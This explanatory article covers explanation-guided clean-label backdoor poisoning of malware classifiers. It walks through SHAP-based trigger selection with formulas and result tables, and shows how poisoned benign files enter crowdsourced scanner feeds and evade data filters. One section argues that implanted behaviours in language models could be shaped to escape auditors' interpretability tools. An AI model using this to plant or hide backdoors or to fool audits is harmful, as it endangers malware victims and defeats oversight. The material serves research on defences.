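# Explanation-guided clean-label backdoors and what they show about hiding implanted behaviours from audits

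## Backdoors, clean labels, feature attributions and audits

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on every other input, so a routine accuracy test will not reveal the backdoor. In an early example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier for US street signs that identified stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever a special sticker was on them.

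An audit is an examination of a model or its training data for hidden or unwanted behaviour. Backdoors make audits difficult because the auditor does not know which pattern triggers the behaviour. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2021) made this harder by using SHAP, a tool for explaining a classifier's decisions, to choose triggers that blend in with harmless software. Auditors of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also plan to use tools that explain what a model is doing. Someone hiding a behaviour in a language model might be able to design it to evade those tools, but Severi and colleagues did not test this. They tested their backdoors against filters on training data, with no auditor reading explanations.

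### How a malware classifier works

Antivirus companies use machine learning to sort programs before anyone runs them. The classifier works from features, which are measurements of the file. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) is the best-known public collection of these measurements. It covers 1.1 million Windows programs, and the 2021 attack used it. For example, one file in the collection is 33,334 bytes long, imports 41 functions from Windows libraries, has no digital signature or debugging section, and contains 170 strings of readable text. Another 256 features count how often each possible byte value occurs in the file.

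Software then converts this description into a fixed list of 2,351 numbers, the feature vector. File size goes in directly. The names of imported functions are harder to convert because there is no limit to the possible names. Anderson and Roth used feature hashing, which assigns each combination of library and function name to one of 1,024 positions in the vector. An attacker can easily make a file larger, but as Severi and colleagues point out, it is extremely difficult to work back from a hashed position to a change in the file that produces a particular value there.

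Every file used for training also has a label, 0 for benign or 1 for malicious, and the training procedure adjusts the classifier until its outputs fit the labels. Anderson and Roth released a baseline model, an ensemble of 100 decision trees, that detected about 93% of the malware in the test set with false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of benign files. They called the dataset relatively easy because it contains only files on which antivirus products largely agreed.

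According to Severi and colleagues, a satisfactory commercial classifier needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs, and security companies often rely on crowdsourced feeds to get them. VirusTotal is one of the largest of these feeds. According to its *How it works* page, any user can submit a file, more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklisting services inspect it, and the partners who run the scanners use the results to improve their own systems. Paying customers may also receive the files.

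The scanners' verdicts then serve as labels. In EMBER, a file counts as benign if no scanner flagged it and malicious if more than 40 did. The current version of the dataset uses a lower threshold for malware. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files, each now represented by 2,568 numbers. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products detected it, and benign if none did on a re-scan at least 30 days after its first submission. They discarded files that fell in between.

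Outsiders have already put custom-made files into this stream. AVID (2023), a public database of weaknesses in AI systems, records a case in which someone used a code-mutating tool to produce many variants of one ransomware program, and a large number of them reached a virus-sharing platform in a short time. Some variants would not run but still counted as the same ransomware. The case did not involve a backdoor, but the files entered through the same point that a backdoor attack would use.

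### Poisoning with correct labels

Poisoning means tampering with a model's training data. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker altered or supplied. EMBER has 600,000 labelled training files, so a poisoning rate of 1% means 6,000 files.

In a malware classifier, the trigger is a set of features with fixed values, such as a particular file size and timestamp. The attacker wants the model to learn to associate this combination with the benign class. The simplest method would be to insert the trigger into malware and label it benign. Gu and colleagues did the equivalent with images, but that method fails here because the scanners assign the labels.

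Wrong labels also make poisoned images easier to find. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) hid 100 mislabelled, poisoned images among 50,000, then trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean. They ranked the 50,000 images by how poorly each label matched that classifier's prediction. The worst 300 included about 20 of the poisoned images, and a person could see at once that their labels were wrong.

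Clean-label poisoning avoids this by adding altered training examples whose labels are still correct. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes such attacks as far harder to detect, because checking labels against contents reveals no mismatch.

An attacker who cannot set labels has to poison benign files. If the attacker submits malware carrying the trigger to a platform, the scanners flag it, it enters the training set as malicious, and the classifier learns to associate the trigger with malware, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants. A harmless program with the same trigger passes the scanners and enters the training set correctly labelled as benign, which strengthens the link between the trigger and the benign class. Once a company has trained and deployed its classifier, the attacker inserts the trigger into real malware and releases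 it.

Correct labels make a backdoor harder to implant, however. A model can learn to classify a recognisable picture of a bird from the bird itself, so training does little to make it rely on a trigger in the corner. When Turner and colleagues restricted the standard attack to correctly labelled images, only one image class exceeded 50% attack success even at 25% poisoning. They then distorted the poisoned images slightly, so that the trigger was easier to learn than the object in the picture. An attacker on a malware classifier can also choose the trigger's features carefully, which requires knowing how much each feature affects the classifier's output.

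### Attributions and the Shapley value

An attribution is a number saying how much one input feature pushed a model's output up or down. A SHAP value is an attribution based on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing the earnings of a team among its members. The rule takes every order in which the team could assemble, records how much the earnings change when a given member joins, and averages the changes. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to models, with features as the members and the model's output as the earnings:

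$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any subset that leaves out feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the values of the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The baseline, $\phi_0 = v(\varnothing)$, is the model's average output when no features are known.

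In this example with invented numbers, a classifier uses two features: whether a file has a digital signature and whether it has a debugging section. Its output is the logit, or log-odds, of malware, so 0 means an even chance and positive numbers mean malware is more likely than not. The file being classified has a signature but no debugging section.

| Feature values known | Expected output |
|---|---|
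| None (the baseline) | 1 |
| Signature present | −1 |
| Debugging section absent | 2 |
| Both | −1 |

If the signature is added first, it moves the output from 1 to −1, a change of −2, and the missing debugging section then adds nothing. If the missing debugging section is added first, it moves the output from 1 to 2, a change of +1, and the signature then moves it from 2 to −1, a change of −3. Each order has a weight of one half, so the signature's attribution is (−2 − 3)/2 = −2.5 and that of the missing debugging section is (0 + 1)/2 = +0.5. The two add up to −2, the difference between the output (−1) and the baseline (1). Together, the features lowered the probability that the file was malware from 73% to 27%.

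Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and it holds for any number of features:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

Severi and colleagues describe the SHAP values of a file as summing to the logit itself, which leaves out the baseline.

The example also shows the sign convention for malware classifiers. A negative SHAP value means the feature pushed the output towards benign, as the signature did, and a positive value means it pushed the output towards malware.

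The formula doesn't fully determine SHAP values, because they depend on the choice of $v$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restates the theorem that the Shapley value is the only attribution with certain desirable properties, and notes that the theorem applies only once someone has fixed $v$. One can average over the unknown features or replace them with values from a reference file, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes how these choices lead to different attributions for the same prediction. SHAP values are also hard to compute exactly. A set of 2,351 features has $2^{2351}$ subsets, so practical versions of SHAP either sample or exploit the structure of one type of model. Kernel SHAP, a version that Lundberg and Lee proposed, is a black-box tool because it uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box tool reads or changes a model's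 internal activations or weights.

### Measuring attacks and defences

The attack success rate is the percentage of malware files, out of those a clean model catches, that the backdoored model classifies as benign once the trigger is added. Suppose a clean model catches 900 out of 1,000 malicious files. If the attacker adds the trigger to those 900 and the backdoored model classifies 450 of them as benign, the attack success rate is 50%. The other 100 files do not count because malware that already passes as benign does not need a backdoor (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *Jigsaw Puzzle*). Severi and colleagues instead report the backdoored model's accuracy on triggered malware, so an accuracy of 30% means an attack success rate of 70%.

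A data filter is a method for finding and removing poisoned examples in training data. Poison recall is the share of poisoned examples that the filter removes, so a filter that removes 1,500 of 6,000 has a poison recall of 25%. High recall alone doesn't show that a filter works well, because deleting the entire training set would score 100%. Judging a filter also requires knowing how many clean files it removes.

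Detectors that produce a score instead of a verdict are usually measured by AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the detector scores a random backdoored case above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with a very high AUC can still miss cases once someone picks a cut-off. The EMBER baseline model separates malware from benign files with an AUC above 0.999, yet it missed about 7% of malware when Anderson and Roth held false alarms below 0.1%.

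### What an auditor can examine

An auditor looking for a backdoor may examine the training data, the trained model, or the explanations the model produces. Each examination requires different access, and the results can differ.

Methods that examine the training data, such as data filters, require access that an outside auditor may not have. Most filters rely on poisoned examples differing from the rest, either as outliers or as a tight cluster. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that such methods work better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data, and worse against stealthy attacks.

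A defender can examine the trained model without the training data. One approach is to search for a small pattern that reliably makes the model assign many different inputs to the same class, to try to reconstruct the trigger. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) presents another method, MNTD, in which the defender trains many models, some clean and some with random backdoors, and then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The paper also considers an adaptive attacker, who knows the detection method and designs the backdoor to evade it.

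To examine explanations, an auditor runs inputs through the model, computes feature attributions and checks whether the decision depends on features that should be irrelevant. Yang and colleagues list feature attribution as one way to recognise an input that carries a trigger. NIST describes an early system, NeuronInspect, that uses explanations to find features on which clean and backdoored models differ. An auditor could also use SHAP in this way, but in the 2021 experiments the attacker used it, and the defences tested were all data filters.

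### The argument from malware classifiers to language models

Auditors of language models search for implanted behaviours, which are behaviours that someone has deliberately trained into a model and not disclosed. This class is wider than backdoors because it also includes behaviours that have no trigger. The argument connecting the 2021 attack to these audits has four steps.

1. Attributions show an attacker where a model is easily moved. In a malware classifier, SHAP values near zero point to features on which the model has little confidence, and strongly negative values point to features that already favour the benign class.
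2. The attacker can use this knowledge to make a trigger that resembles ordinary data, for instance by assembling it from values that many benign files share.
3. Such a trigger escapes the checks that auditors use. Severi and colleagues describe the stealthiest version of their attack as "very difficult to detect with common defenses".
4. Large language models are similar enough to malware classifiers for us to expect the same there. Someone with access to an auditor's interpretability tools, which are methods for working out how a model arrives at its outputs, could shape an implanted behaviour so that those tools miss it.

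The first three steps follow Severi and colleagues' account of their own attack. The researchers only suggested that explanation-guided strategies could apply to "other feature-based models, outside of the security domain".

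## How attributions pick the features and values of a trigger

An attacker building a trigger for a malware classifier has to choose which features to include and what value to give each one. Trial and error is impractical because the EMBER dataset has 2,351 features and every test would require training another classifier. In *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020), the preprint of the 2021 paper, Severi, Meyer and colleagues instead trained a clean classifier, computed SHAP values for the training files, and used those values to choose the trigger before poisoning any data.

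### What the attacker knows and controls

The attacker influences training only through the benign files they submit. Gu and colleagues assumed a victim who outsources training or adapts a ready-made model. Severi and colleagues thought this unlikely for security companies, which avoid risk and usually train their classifiers in-house.

Write $F_c$ for the classifier trained on clean data, $F_b$ for the one trained on poisoned data, $x$ for an ordinary file and $m_T$ for a malware file carrying the trigger $T$. With 0 for benign and 1 for malicious, an ideal backdoor satisfies

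$$F_b(x) = F_c(x), \qquad F_c(m_T) = 1, \qquad F_b(m_T) = 0.$$

The condition $F_c(m_T) = 1$ means that a clean classifier still detects malware carrying the trigger, so the malware evades detection only because of the poisoning. Some of the triggers in the experiments did not meet this condition. The attacker also wants to poison few files and change few features.

The most powerful attacker in the experiments knows the model and all its training data, and can set any feature to any value found in a benign training file. Severi and colleagues also tested weaker attackers who lack the model, have only a fifth of the data, or can change only a few features. All of them still know which features the classifier uses, an assumption the researchers list as a limitation.

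### Two places to put a trigger

Adding the same trigger to thousands of benign files creates a dense group of benign examples in one part of the feature space. During training, the classifier shifts its decision boundary between benign and malicious files to fit this group. The shift may be small if many ordinary files lie nearby or if the features outside the trigger are strong evidence on their own. It is larger where ordinary files are scarce or the classifier has little confidence.

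One strategy is therefore to target a region of the feature space where the model has low confidence. The attacker picks values that are rare, or that barely shift the prediction towards either class, so that the poisoned files supply most of the evidence about them.

In the other strategy, the attacker builds the trigger from values that many benign files share and that the classifier already associates strongly with harmless software. The poisoned files then resemble many benign files, but those benign files also influence the classifier's decision boundary, so each poisoned file has less effect on it.

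The attacker uses SHAP values to find these regions. For one benign file in the paper, the classifier output a logit of −0.15, a 46% probability of malware. The version number of the linker, the tool that assembled the program, pushed the output strongly towards benign, while the number of sections that were both readable and executable pushed it strongly towards malware. But the trigger has to work on almost any malware, so the attacker adds up SHAP values over many files.

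### Scoring features and values

Let $S_{ij}$ be the SHAP value of feature $j$ in file $i$. Severi and colleagues scored features in two ways:

$$\text{LargeSHAP}(j) = \sum_i S_{ij}, \qquad \text{LargeAbsSHAP}(j) = \sum_i |S_{ij}|.$$

LargeSHAP sums a feature's SHAP values with their signs. A large negative total means the feature usually pushes files towards benign, and a total near zero means it favours neither class overall. LargeAbsSHAP drops the signs before summing, so it measures how much the feature matters in either direction. If a feature has a SHAP value of +1 in half the files and −1 in the other half, its LargeSHAP total is zero, but LargeAbsSHAP ranks it among the most important features.

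The attacker then needs a value for each chosen feature. Most arbitrary numbers would make no sense in a real program, so the attacker chooses only from values that already occur in the data. MinPopulation, the simplest value selector, picks the value that occurs least often and does not use SHAP.

CountSHAP looks for common values that point towards benign. If $c_v$ is the number of files in which the feature has value $v$, it picks the value that minimises

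$$\alpha\,\frac{1}{c_v} + \beta \sum_{i\,:\,x_{ij} = v} S_{ij}.$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both 1 in the experiments. A value found in 1,000 files with an average SHAP value of −0.2 scores about −200, so it is chosen over a value with the same average found in only 10 files, which scores −1.9.

CountAbsSHAP replaces the SHAP values with their absolute values:

$$\alpha\,\frac{1}{c_v} + \beta \sum_{i\,:\,x_{ij} = v} |S_{ij}|.$$

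Severi and colleagues meant this as a compromise between MinPopulation and CountSHAP that would choose fairly common values on which the classifier has little confidence. With both weights at 1, however, the formula favours rare values. If a value occurs in $c$ files and its average absolute SHAP value is $a$, its score is $1/c + ca$, which is lowest at $c = 1/\sqrt{a}$. For $a = 0.0001$, the score is lowest at 100 files, out of 600,000 in the training set. A value found in 100,000 files would score 10 instead of 0.02, so a common value is chosen only if its SHAP values are almost exactly zero.

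### Choosing values separately or one after another

Severi and colleagues combined these selectors into two methods. In independent selection, LargeAbsSHAP picks all the features, then MinPopulation or CountAbsSHAP picks a value for each one separately. Each choice scores best on its own measure, but the combination may never occur in a real program. On EMBER, even three or four features chosen this way usually formed a combination found in no existing file.

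Greedy combined selection builds the trigger one feature at a time:

1. Use LargeSHAP to find the feature with the most negative total.
2. Use CountSHAP to choose a value for it.
3. Discard every file that does not have that value.
4. Repeat with the remaining files and features until the trigger is long enough.

Discarding files that don't match the earlier choices keeps each new choice consistent with them, so at least one existing file always matches the whole trigger. In practice, hundreds or thousands of files still matched triggers of up to 32 features.

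The following table shows six invented benign files. Each cell gives a feature's value, with its SHAP value in brackets. The published algorithm runs on all the attacker's training data, but benign files are enough to show how it works.

| File | Linker version | Writable sections | URLs in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 (−0.9) | 2 (−0.2) | 0 (−0.4) |
| B | 9 (−0.8) | 2 (−0.1) | 0 (−0.5) |
| C | 9 (−0.7) | 3 (−0.3) | 0 (−0.3) |
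| D | 14 (−0.3) | 1 (−0.9) | 5 (+0.2) |
| E | 14 (−0.2) | 1 (−0.8) | 5 (+0.1) |
| F | 6 (+0.1) | 1 (−0.4) | 2 (+0.1) |
| Total | −2.8 | −2.7 | −0.8 |

The linker version has the most negative total, so the greedy method starts there. Version 9 occurs in three files whose SHAP values sum to −2.4, so its CountSHAP score is 1/3 − 2.4 = −2.07. Version 14 scores 1/2 − 0.5 = 0 and version 6 scores 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. The method chooses version 9 and discards files D, E and F.

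The other two features now swap ranks. Over all six files, writable sections had a much more negative total than URLs, but most of that total came from files that have since been removed. In A, B and C, the total is −0.6 for writable sections and −1.2 for URLs, so the method picks URLs next, with the value 0, which all three files share. For writable sections, the value 2 scores 1/2 − 0.3 = 0.2 and the value 3 scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the method picks 2. The finished trigger is linker version 9, no URLs and two writable sections, which files A and B match.

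Independent selection gives different results on the same table. MinPopulation picks the rarest value in each column, which gives linker version 6, three writable sections and two URLs. CountAbsSHAP picks linker version 14, two writable sections and five URLs. No file in the table matches either trigger.

### How often the triggers worked

Severi and colleagues attacked a classifier built with LightGBM, the decision-tree software behind EMBER's baseline model, and EmberNN, a four-layer neural network they designed. They inserted the trigger only into malware that the clean model had caught, and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives attack success rates at a poisoning rate of 1%, or 6,000 files, for the attacker who knows everything and can change any feature.

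| Classifier and trigger size | Independent, CountAbsSHAP | Independent, MinPopulation | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, 4 features | 59.7% | 69.1% | 45.7% |
| LightGBM, 8 features | 97.2% | 85.1% | 76.3% |
| LightGBM, 16 features | >99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| EmberNN, 16 features | 63.2% | 66.5% | 88.9% |
| EmberNN, 32 features | 79.6% | 87.9% | 94.9% |
| EmberNN, 128 features | 98.3% | 98.4% | 99.2% |

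With eight features, the best independent trigger cut LightGBM's accuracy on triggered malware to 2.8%. Accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. Even with 1,500 poisoned files, a rate of 0.25%, this trigger succeeded 69% of the time. The greedy trigger was weaker than the independent one at eight features, as expected from the strategy, but matched it at 16.

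The neural network needed much longer triggers, and extra poison sometimes made the attack less successful. With 16 features chosen by LargeAbsSHAP and CountAbsSHAP, the success rate fell from 79% at 3,000 poisoned files to 63% at 6,000 and 46% at 12,000. The greedy trigger's success rate stayed between 88% and 90% throughout.

A later experiment suggests why. Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, rebuilt the 2021 triggers and also tested them on an unpoisoned neural network. Greedy triggers of 4, 8 and 16 features made the network miss 56%, 74% and 81% of the malware it had previously caught, while independent triggers had no such effect.

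On a neural network, then, much of the greedy trigger's success is ordinary evasion. The clean model already treats the trigger's values as benign, so adding enough of them to malware can outweigh the features that mark it as malicious. The usual attack success rate includes these cases because it requires only that the clean model detect the malware before the trigger is added. A small amount of poisoning even made Tian and colleagues' four-feature greedy trigger less effective. With 30 poisoned files, its success rate fell from 56% to between 25% and 45%, depending on which files they poisoned.

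The same explanation does not obviously apply to LightGBM. The eight-feature greedy trigger's success rate on that model rose from 50% to 82% as the number of poisoned files grew from 1,500 to 12,000, so poisoning clearly contributed. Independent triggers can also evade a model that has not been poisoned. Tian and colleagues found that 32-feature triggers of all three kinds got at least 86% of malware past a clean neural network for Android apps.

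### Attackers with less access

An attacker without the victim's model can compute SHAP values on a surrogate, a stand-in model they train using the same features. Severi and colleagues tested this with 16-feature triggers, using their neural network and LightGBM classifiers as surrogates for each other. A greedy trigger computed on the neural network lowered LightGBM's accuracy on triggered malware by about 82 percentage points at 1% poisoning. The attack also worked with LightGBM as the surrogate, though LightGBM was generally easier to attack than the neural network.

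Limited data made even less difference. When the researchers trained a LightGBM surrogate on 20% of the training data and used it to calculate a 16-feature independent trigger, the attack on the model trained on the full set had essentially the same result as with all the data.

Restricting the features weakened the attack much more. Severi and colleagues discarded 2,316 of EMBER's 2,351 features because they come from hashing. Some of the other 35 depend on one another; for example, adding a writable section also increases the total number of sections. This left 17 features that they could generally set without breaking the program. One trigger for LightGBM included 41 writable sections, 279 URLs, a file size of 1,202,385 bytes and a timestamp from September 2011. When the researchers altered real benign programs this way, the programs kept their benign labels in a sandbox test and under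 two commercial antivirus scanners.

With all 17 safe features and 1% poisoning, attack success on LightGBM was 44% for CountAbsSHAP, 41% for MinPopulation and 17% for the greedy method. On the neural network, success rates were 17%, 59% and 15%. The greedy method lost the most, as it had succeeded 99.9% of the time on LightGBM with 16 unrestricted features. It needs features that already point strongly towards benign, and the safe set may include too few of them. Doubling the poisoning rate to 2% raised attack success on LightGBM to roughly what the unrestricted attacker had achieved at 1%.

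When Severi and colleagues combined the restrictions, an attacker with 17 features and only a surrogate model succeeded about 45% of the time against LightGBM and 43% against the neural network. Another attacker used Kernel SHAP, the black-box version, and reached 55% against LightGBM. The attackers therefore did not need white-box access to the model for the search.

### Other datasets and other files to poison

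The published version of the attack also covered Android apps and PDF documents. *Poisoning static malware classification*, a set of lecture slides by Severi, Meyer and colleagues, gives the results for 30-feature triggers at 1% poisoning. The attack succeeded about 75% of the time against a PDF classifier that used a random forest, another model made of decision trees. Results varied more between runs because the dataset had only 10,000 files. The attack succeeded around 40% of the time against a linear classifier for Android apps, where the attacker estimated each feature's importance on a surrogate.

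These attacks poisoned randomly chosen benign files, which later turned out to be a weak choice. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) varied the trigger values and the files that received them. They held the trigger features fixed, so their greedy selector chose only values. They used 17 features on the 2018 edition of EMBER and 19 on 64-bit Windows programs from EMBER2024, with LightGBM classifiers and 1% poisoning.

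| Dataset and files poisoned | MinPopulation | CountAbsSHAP | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER 2018, random benign files | 77.7% | 69.7% | 46.9% |
| EMBER 2018, benign files resembling malware | 97.9% | 98.9% | 86.9% |
| EMBER2024, random benign files | 15.7% | 15.4% | 7.2% |
| EMBER2024, benign files resembling malware | 99.1% | 99.0% | 72.3% |

Each figure is an average of three runs, and some varied widely; the greedy result in the last row has a standard deviation of 17.5 points. The choice of files still had a clear effect. On EMBER2024, it raised the success rate of the same kind of trigger from about 16% of malware to 99%. Utomo and colleagues explain that benign files resembling malware lie close to the decision boundary, which makes it easier for the model to associate the trigger with the benign class. These experiments changed only feature vectors, so they do not show that working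 programs could carry every trigger.

An attacker can also alter benign programs to look more like malware before adding the trigger. Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *RAMP*, and it greatly improved the attack when only a small share of the files was poisoned.

### Whether the attack needs SHAP

Nothing in these results shows that attributions are the only way to find a good trigger. MinPopulation already chooses values by counting, although SHAP still chooses the features. Tian and colleagues removed SHAP from both decisions. They divided each feature's range into about five segments and calculated its variation ratio,

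$$VR = 1 - \frac{f_m}{N},$$

where $f_m$ is the number of files in the fullest segment and $N$ is the total number of files. A low ratio means that nearly all files crowd into one segment and leave the rest almost empty. They took the features with the lowest ratios and gave each one the rarest value in its emptiest segment. For the number of empty sections in a program, MinPopulation chose 6, which lies close to many ordinary files, whereas their method chose 17, far from almost all of them.

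They combined these triggers with benign files that were unlike most other benign files. With 30 poisoned files, 0.01% of EMBER's benign training set, a four-feature trigger succeeded 99.8% of the time against a neural network. With the same kind of files, the 2021 triggers succeeded between 40% and 51% of the time. In one experiment, a single poisoned file reduced the network's accuracy on triggered malware to zero.

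Tian and colleagues argue from this that sparse values matter far more than values that already look benign, and that placing a trigger in a crowded region is a mistake if potency is the goal. In a crowded region, the model has to keep classifying the existing files correctly, which limits how much it can change. In an empty region, it can fit the poisoned files without losing accuracy elsewhere. The same argument explains why CountAbsSHAP, which tends to pick rare values, did well against LightGBM. It does not address stealth, which was the reason for using a crowded region.

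The advantage also depended on the type of model. When Tian and colleagues calculated triggers on a neural network and used them against LightGBM, their method did no better than the SHAP-based ones. They attribute this to the way tree models build if-then rules. SHAP is a convenient and general search tool for this attack, but simple counting works better on some models.

### Searching with an explanation tool and evading one

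Severi and colleagues used SHAP to search for a trigger's features and values. Every selector except MinPopulation, which only counts feature values, takes as input $S(F_c, X)$, the SHAP values of a clean classifier $F_c$ on the training data $X$. The attacker finishes using these SHAP values before the backdoored classifier $F_b$ exists.

To deceive an auditor who reads explanations, an attacker would have to control a different set of SHAP values, $S(F_b, m_T)$, computed for the backdoored classifier on malware carrying the trigger. The attacker would have to poison a trial model, compute explanations of its decisions, revise the trigger, and repeat these steps until the trigger no longer stood out. The 2021 attack has no such step, and none of its scoring formulas penalises a trigger for being visible in an explanation.

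Severi and colleagues also never computed explanations of the poisoned model to see whether the trigger features stood out. Their defence experiments used SHAP only to choose the 32 features for the data filters to examine, and those SHAP values again came from a clean model.

A feature value's attribution can change after poisoning, so an auditor may not see the attribution it had in the clean model. CountAbsSHAP picks feature values whose SHAP values are near zero in $F_c$, but the poisoning is meant to make their combination matter in $F_b$. If adding the trigger to a malware file lowers the backdoored model's logit by 5, local accuracy requires the file's SHAP values to add up to 5 less than before, but it does not determine how much of that drop falls on the trigger's own features. A greedy trigger might be harder to notice because an auditor would expect its feature values to have negative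 SHAP values anyway, though Severi and colleagues chose those feature values to resemble benign files in the training data, not to make explanations look normal.

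## How well the trigger hides in benign data, and what hiding costs

The greedy method builds a trigger from values that real benign files share, so the poisoned files should be hard to find in the training set. Severi and colleagues tested this by running three data filters on their poisoned data. None of the filters isolated the files with the greedy trigger, but that trigger was much weaker than the independent ones against LightGBM. In later experiments, choosing more carefully which benign files to poison reduced this weakness.

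### What blending in means

A trigger blends in when a filter cannot separate the poisoned files from ordinary benign ones. Let $r_P$ be the filter's poison recall and $r_B$ the share of clean benign files that it removes. The trigger blends in if

$$r_P \lesssim r_B,$$

meaning that the filter removes poisoned files at about the same rate as clean ones, or at a lower rate. A filter that removes 15% of both groups works no better than deleting 15% of the files at random.

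The definition applies to one filter and one set of features at a time. A trigger of 17 values may stand out when a filter examines 32 features and go unnoticed when it examines all 2,351. The definition also covers only the training data. A data filter doesn't compute explanations of the backdoored model, so a trigger that gets past the filter could still be obvious to an auditor who reads SHAP values.

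### How the three filters work

Severi and colleagues gave the defender the poisoned training data, a small set of trusted files, and the knowledge that the attacker would target important features. The filters therefore examined only the 32 features that mattered most to a clean model.

The spectral signatures filter looks for the direction in which the benign files vary most. If the poisoned files form a separate group, they should lie far out along that direction. In the standard version, file $x_i$ gets the score

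$$s_i = \bigl((x_i - \bar{x}) \cdot v\bigr)^2,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average file and $v$ is the direction of greatest variation. Severi and colleagues removed the 15% of files with the highest scores.

The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN groups files that lie close together, so thousands of files with the same trigger values should form an unusually tight cluster. Severi and colleagues set the minimum cluster size to 3,000 files and calculated a silhouette score, which compares a file's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. They then removed files from each cluster with a probability that depended on this score.

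Isolation Forest looks for unusual files by repeatedly picking a random feature and splitting the files at a random threshold between its lowest and highest values. Unusual files end up alone after few splits. Suppose one file in a sample has 41 writable sections and the others have at most five. A random split between 0 and 41 then has an 88% chance of separating that file from the rest.

Isolation Forest can pick out the 6,000 poisoned files, even though so many share identical trigger values, because it normally builds each tree from a random sample of 256 files. About 2% of the benign files were poisoned, so a typical sample contains only about five of them, and a few cuts are enough to isolate such a small group.

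### What the filters found in 2021

Severi and colleagues tested the filters against 6,000 poisoned files, with triggers made from the 17 features that an attacker can set in a working program. The table shows the attack success rate before filtering, then each filter's poison recall and the share of the roughly 300,000 benign training files it removed.

| Classifier and trigger | Attack success | Isolation Forest | HDBSCAN | Spectral signatures |
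|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, MinPopulation | 41% | 100% / 4% | 64% / 34% | 16% / 15% |
| LightGBM, CountAbsSHAP | 44% | 100% / 4% | 56% / 31% | 16% / 15% |
| LightGBM, greedy | 17% | 3% / 3% | 27% / 38% | 5% / 15% |
| EmberNN, MinPopulation | 59% | 100% / 5% | 51% / 46% | 15% / 15% |
| EmberNN, CountAbsSHAP | 17% | 100% / 5% | 42% / 42% | 15% / 15% |
| EmberNN, greedy | 15% | 3% / 4% | 27% / 40% | 15% / 15% |

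Isolation Forest found every file with an independent trigger and removed few benign files. With the greedy trigger on LightGBM, it found 204 of the 6,000 poisoned files (3.4%) and removed 3.0% of the benign files, so that trigger blends in almost perfectly by the definition above.

The other two filters worked poorly even against the independent triggers. Spectral signatures did little better than chance, removing about the same share of poisoned files as of benign ones. HDBSCAN had some success against the independent triggers on LightGBM but discarded about a third of the benign files. Against MinPopulation on the neural network, HDBSCAN removed about half the poisoned files and nearly half the benign ones, so the proportion of poison was almost unchanged. After filtering, accuracy on triggered malware fell from 41% to 35%, which means the attack worked slightly better.

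On LightGBM, the greedy trigger succeeded less than half as often as the independent ones. All three triggers used the same 17 features, so the difference comes from the values assigned to those features. On the neural network, hiding did not reduce success compared with CountAbsSHAP, which was about as weak as the greedy trigger and had no protection from Isolation Forest.

The greedy trigger succeeds less often than the independent triggers on unfiltered data, but more often after filtering. When Severi and colleagues removed the files that Isolation Forest flagged and retrained LightGBM, the independent triggers succeeded less than 1% of the time, while the greedy trigger still succeeded 16%. An attacker who expects this filter would therefore choose the greedy trigger.

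However, the share of poisoned files a filter removes does not fully predict its effect. Filtering with spectral signatures removed about 15% of the poisoned files in all three attacks on the neural network. Accuracy on triggered malware rose from 41% to 64% for MinPopulation and from 85% to 97% for the greedy trigger, but only from 83% to 86% for CountAbsSHAP. The particular files removed, or ordinary variation between training runs, must also have affected the results.

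Isolation Forest's success depended heavily on the choice of 32 features. When Severi and colleagues ran it on all of EMBER's features, it found only about 1% of the poisoned files. It found 0% of the poisoned Android apps and 12.5% of the poisoned PDFs. A random cut among 2,351 features lands on one of the 17 trigger features less than 1% of the time, so most cuts miss the trigger. Later filters also use feature importance to narrow the search.

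These filter results don't cover the strongest greedy triggers, which used features from the full set, so it is unclear whether those triggers would also have escaped Isolation Forest.

The independent triggers were also conspicuous because adding them to benign files often made a clean neural network misclassify nearly all of those files as malicious. A company that already had a trustworthy network could therefore find many of the files poisoned with these triggers by looking for files labelled benign that its network classifies as malicious. The greedy trigger changed the clean network's accuracy on benign files by only about 0.3 percentage points.

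### Changing only the values

Utomo and colleagues studied this trade-off in more detail by fixing the trigger features and comparing eight ways of choosing their values. Three came from the 2021 paper, including the greedy selector, which they call CombinedSHAP. The other five were new:

- LowSignedSHAP picks values that push the model towards benign.
- FreqBoundedSigned does the same but only considers values within a set frequency range.
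- CorrCountAbsSHAP picks values with small SHAP values that also occur together in real files.
- BenignPrototype copies values from typical benign files.
- Quantile95 takes a value from the 95th percentile of each feature, which is high but not extreme.

The researchers trained LightGBM classifiers on a fifth of each dataset's labelled training files and poisoned 1% of those files. They set Isolation Forest to treat 2% of the files as anomalies, so random deletion would achieve a poison recall of about 2%. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate without filtering, followed by Isolation Forest's poison recall.

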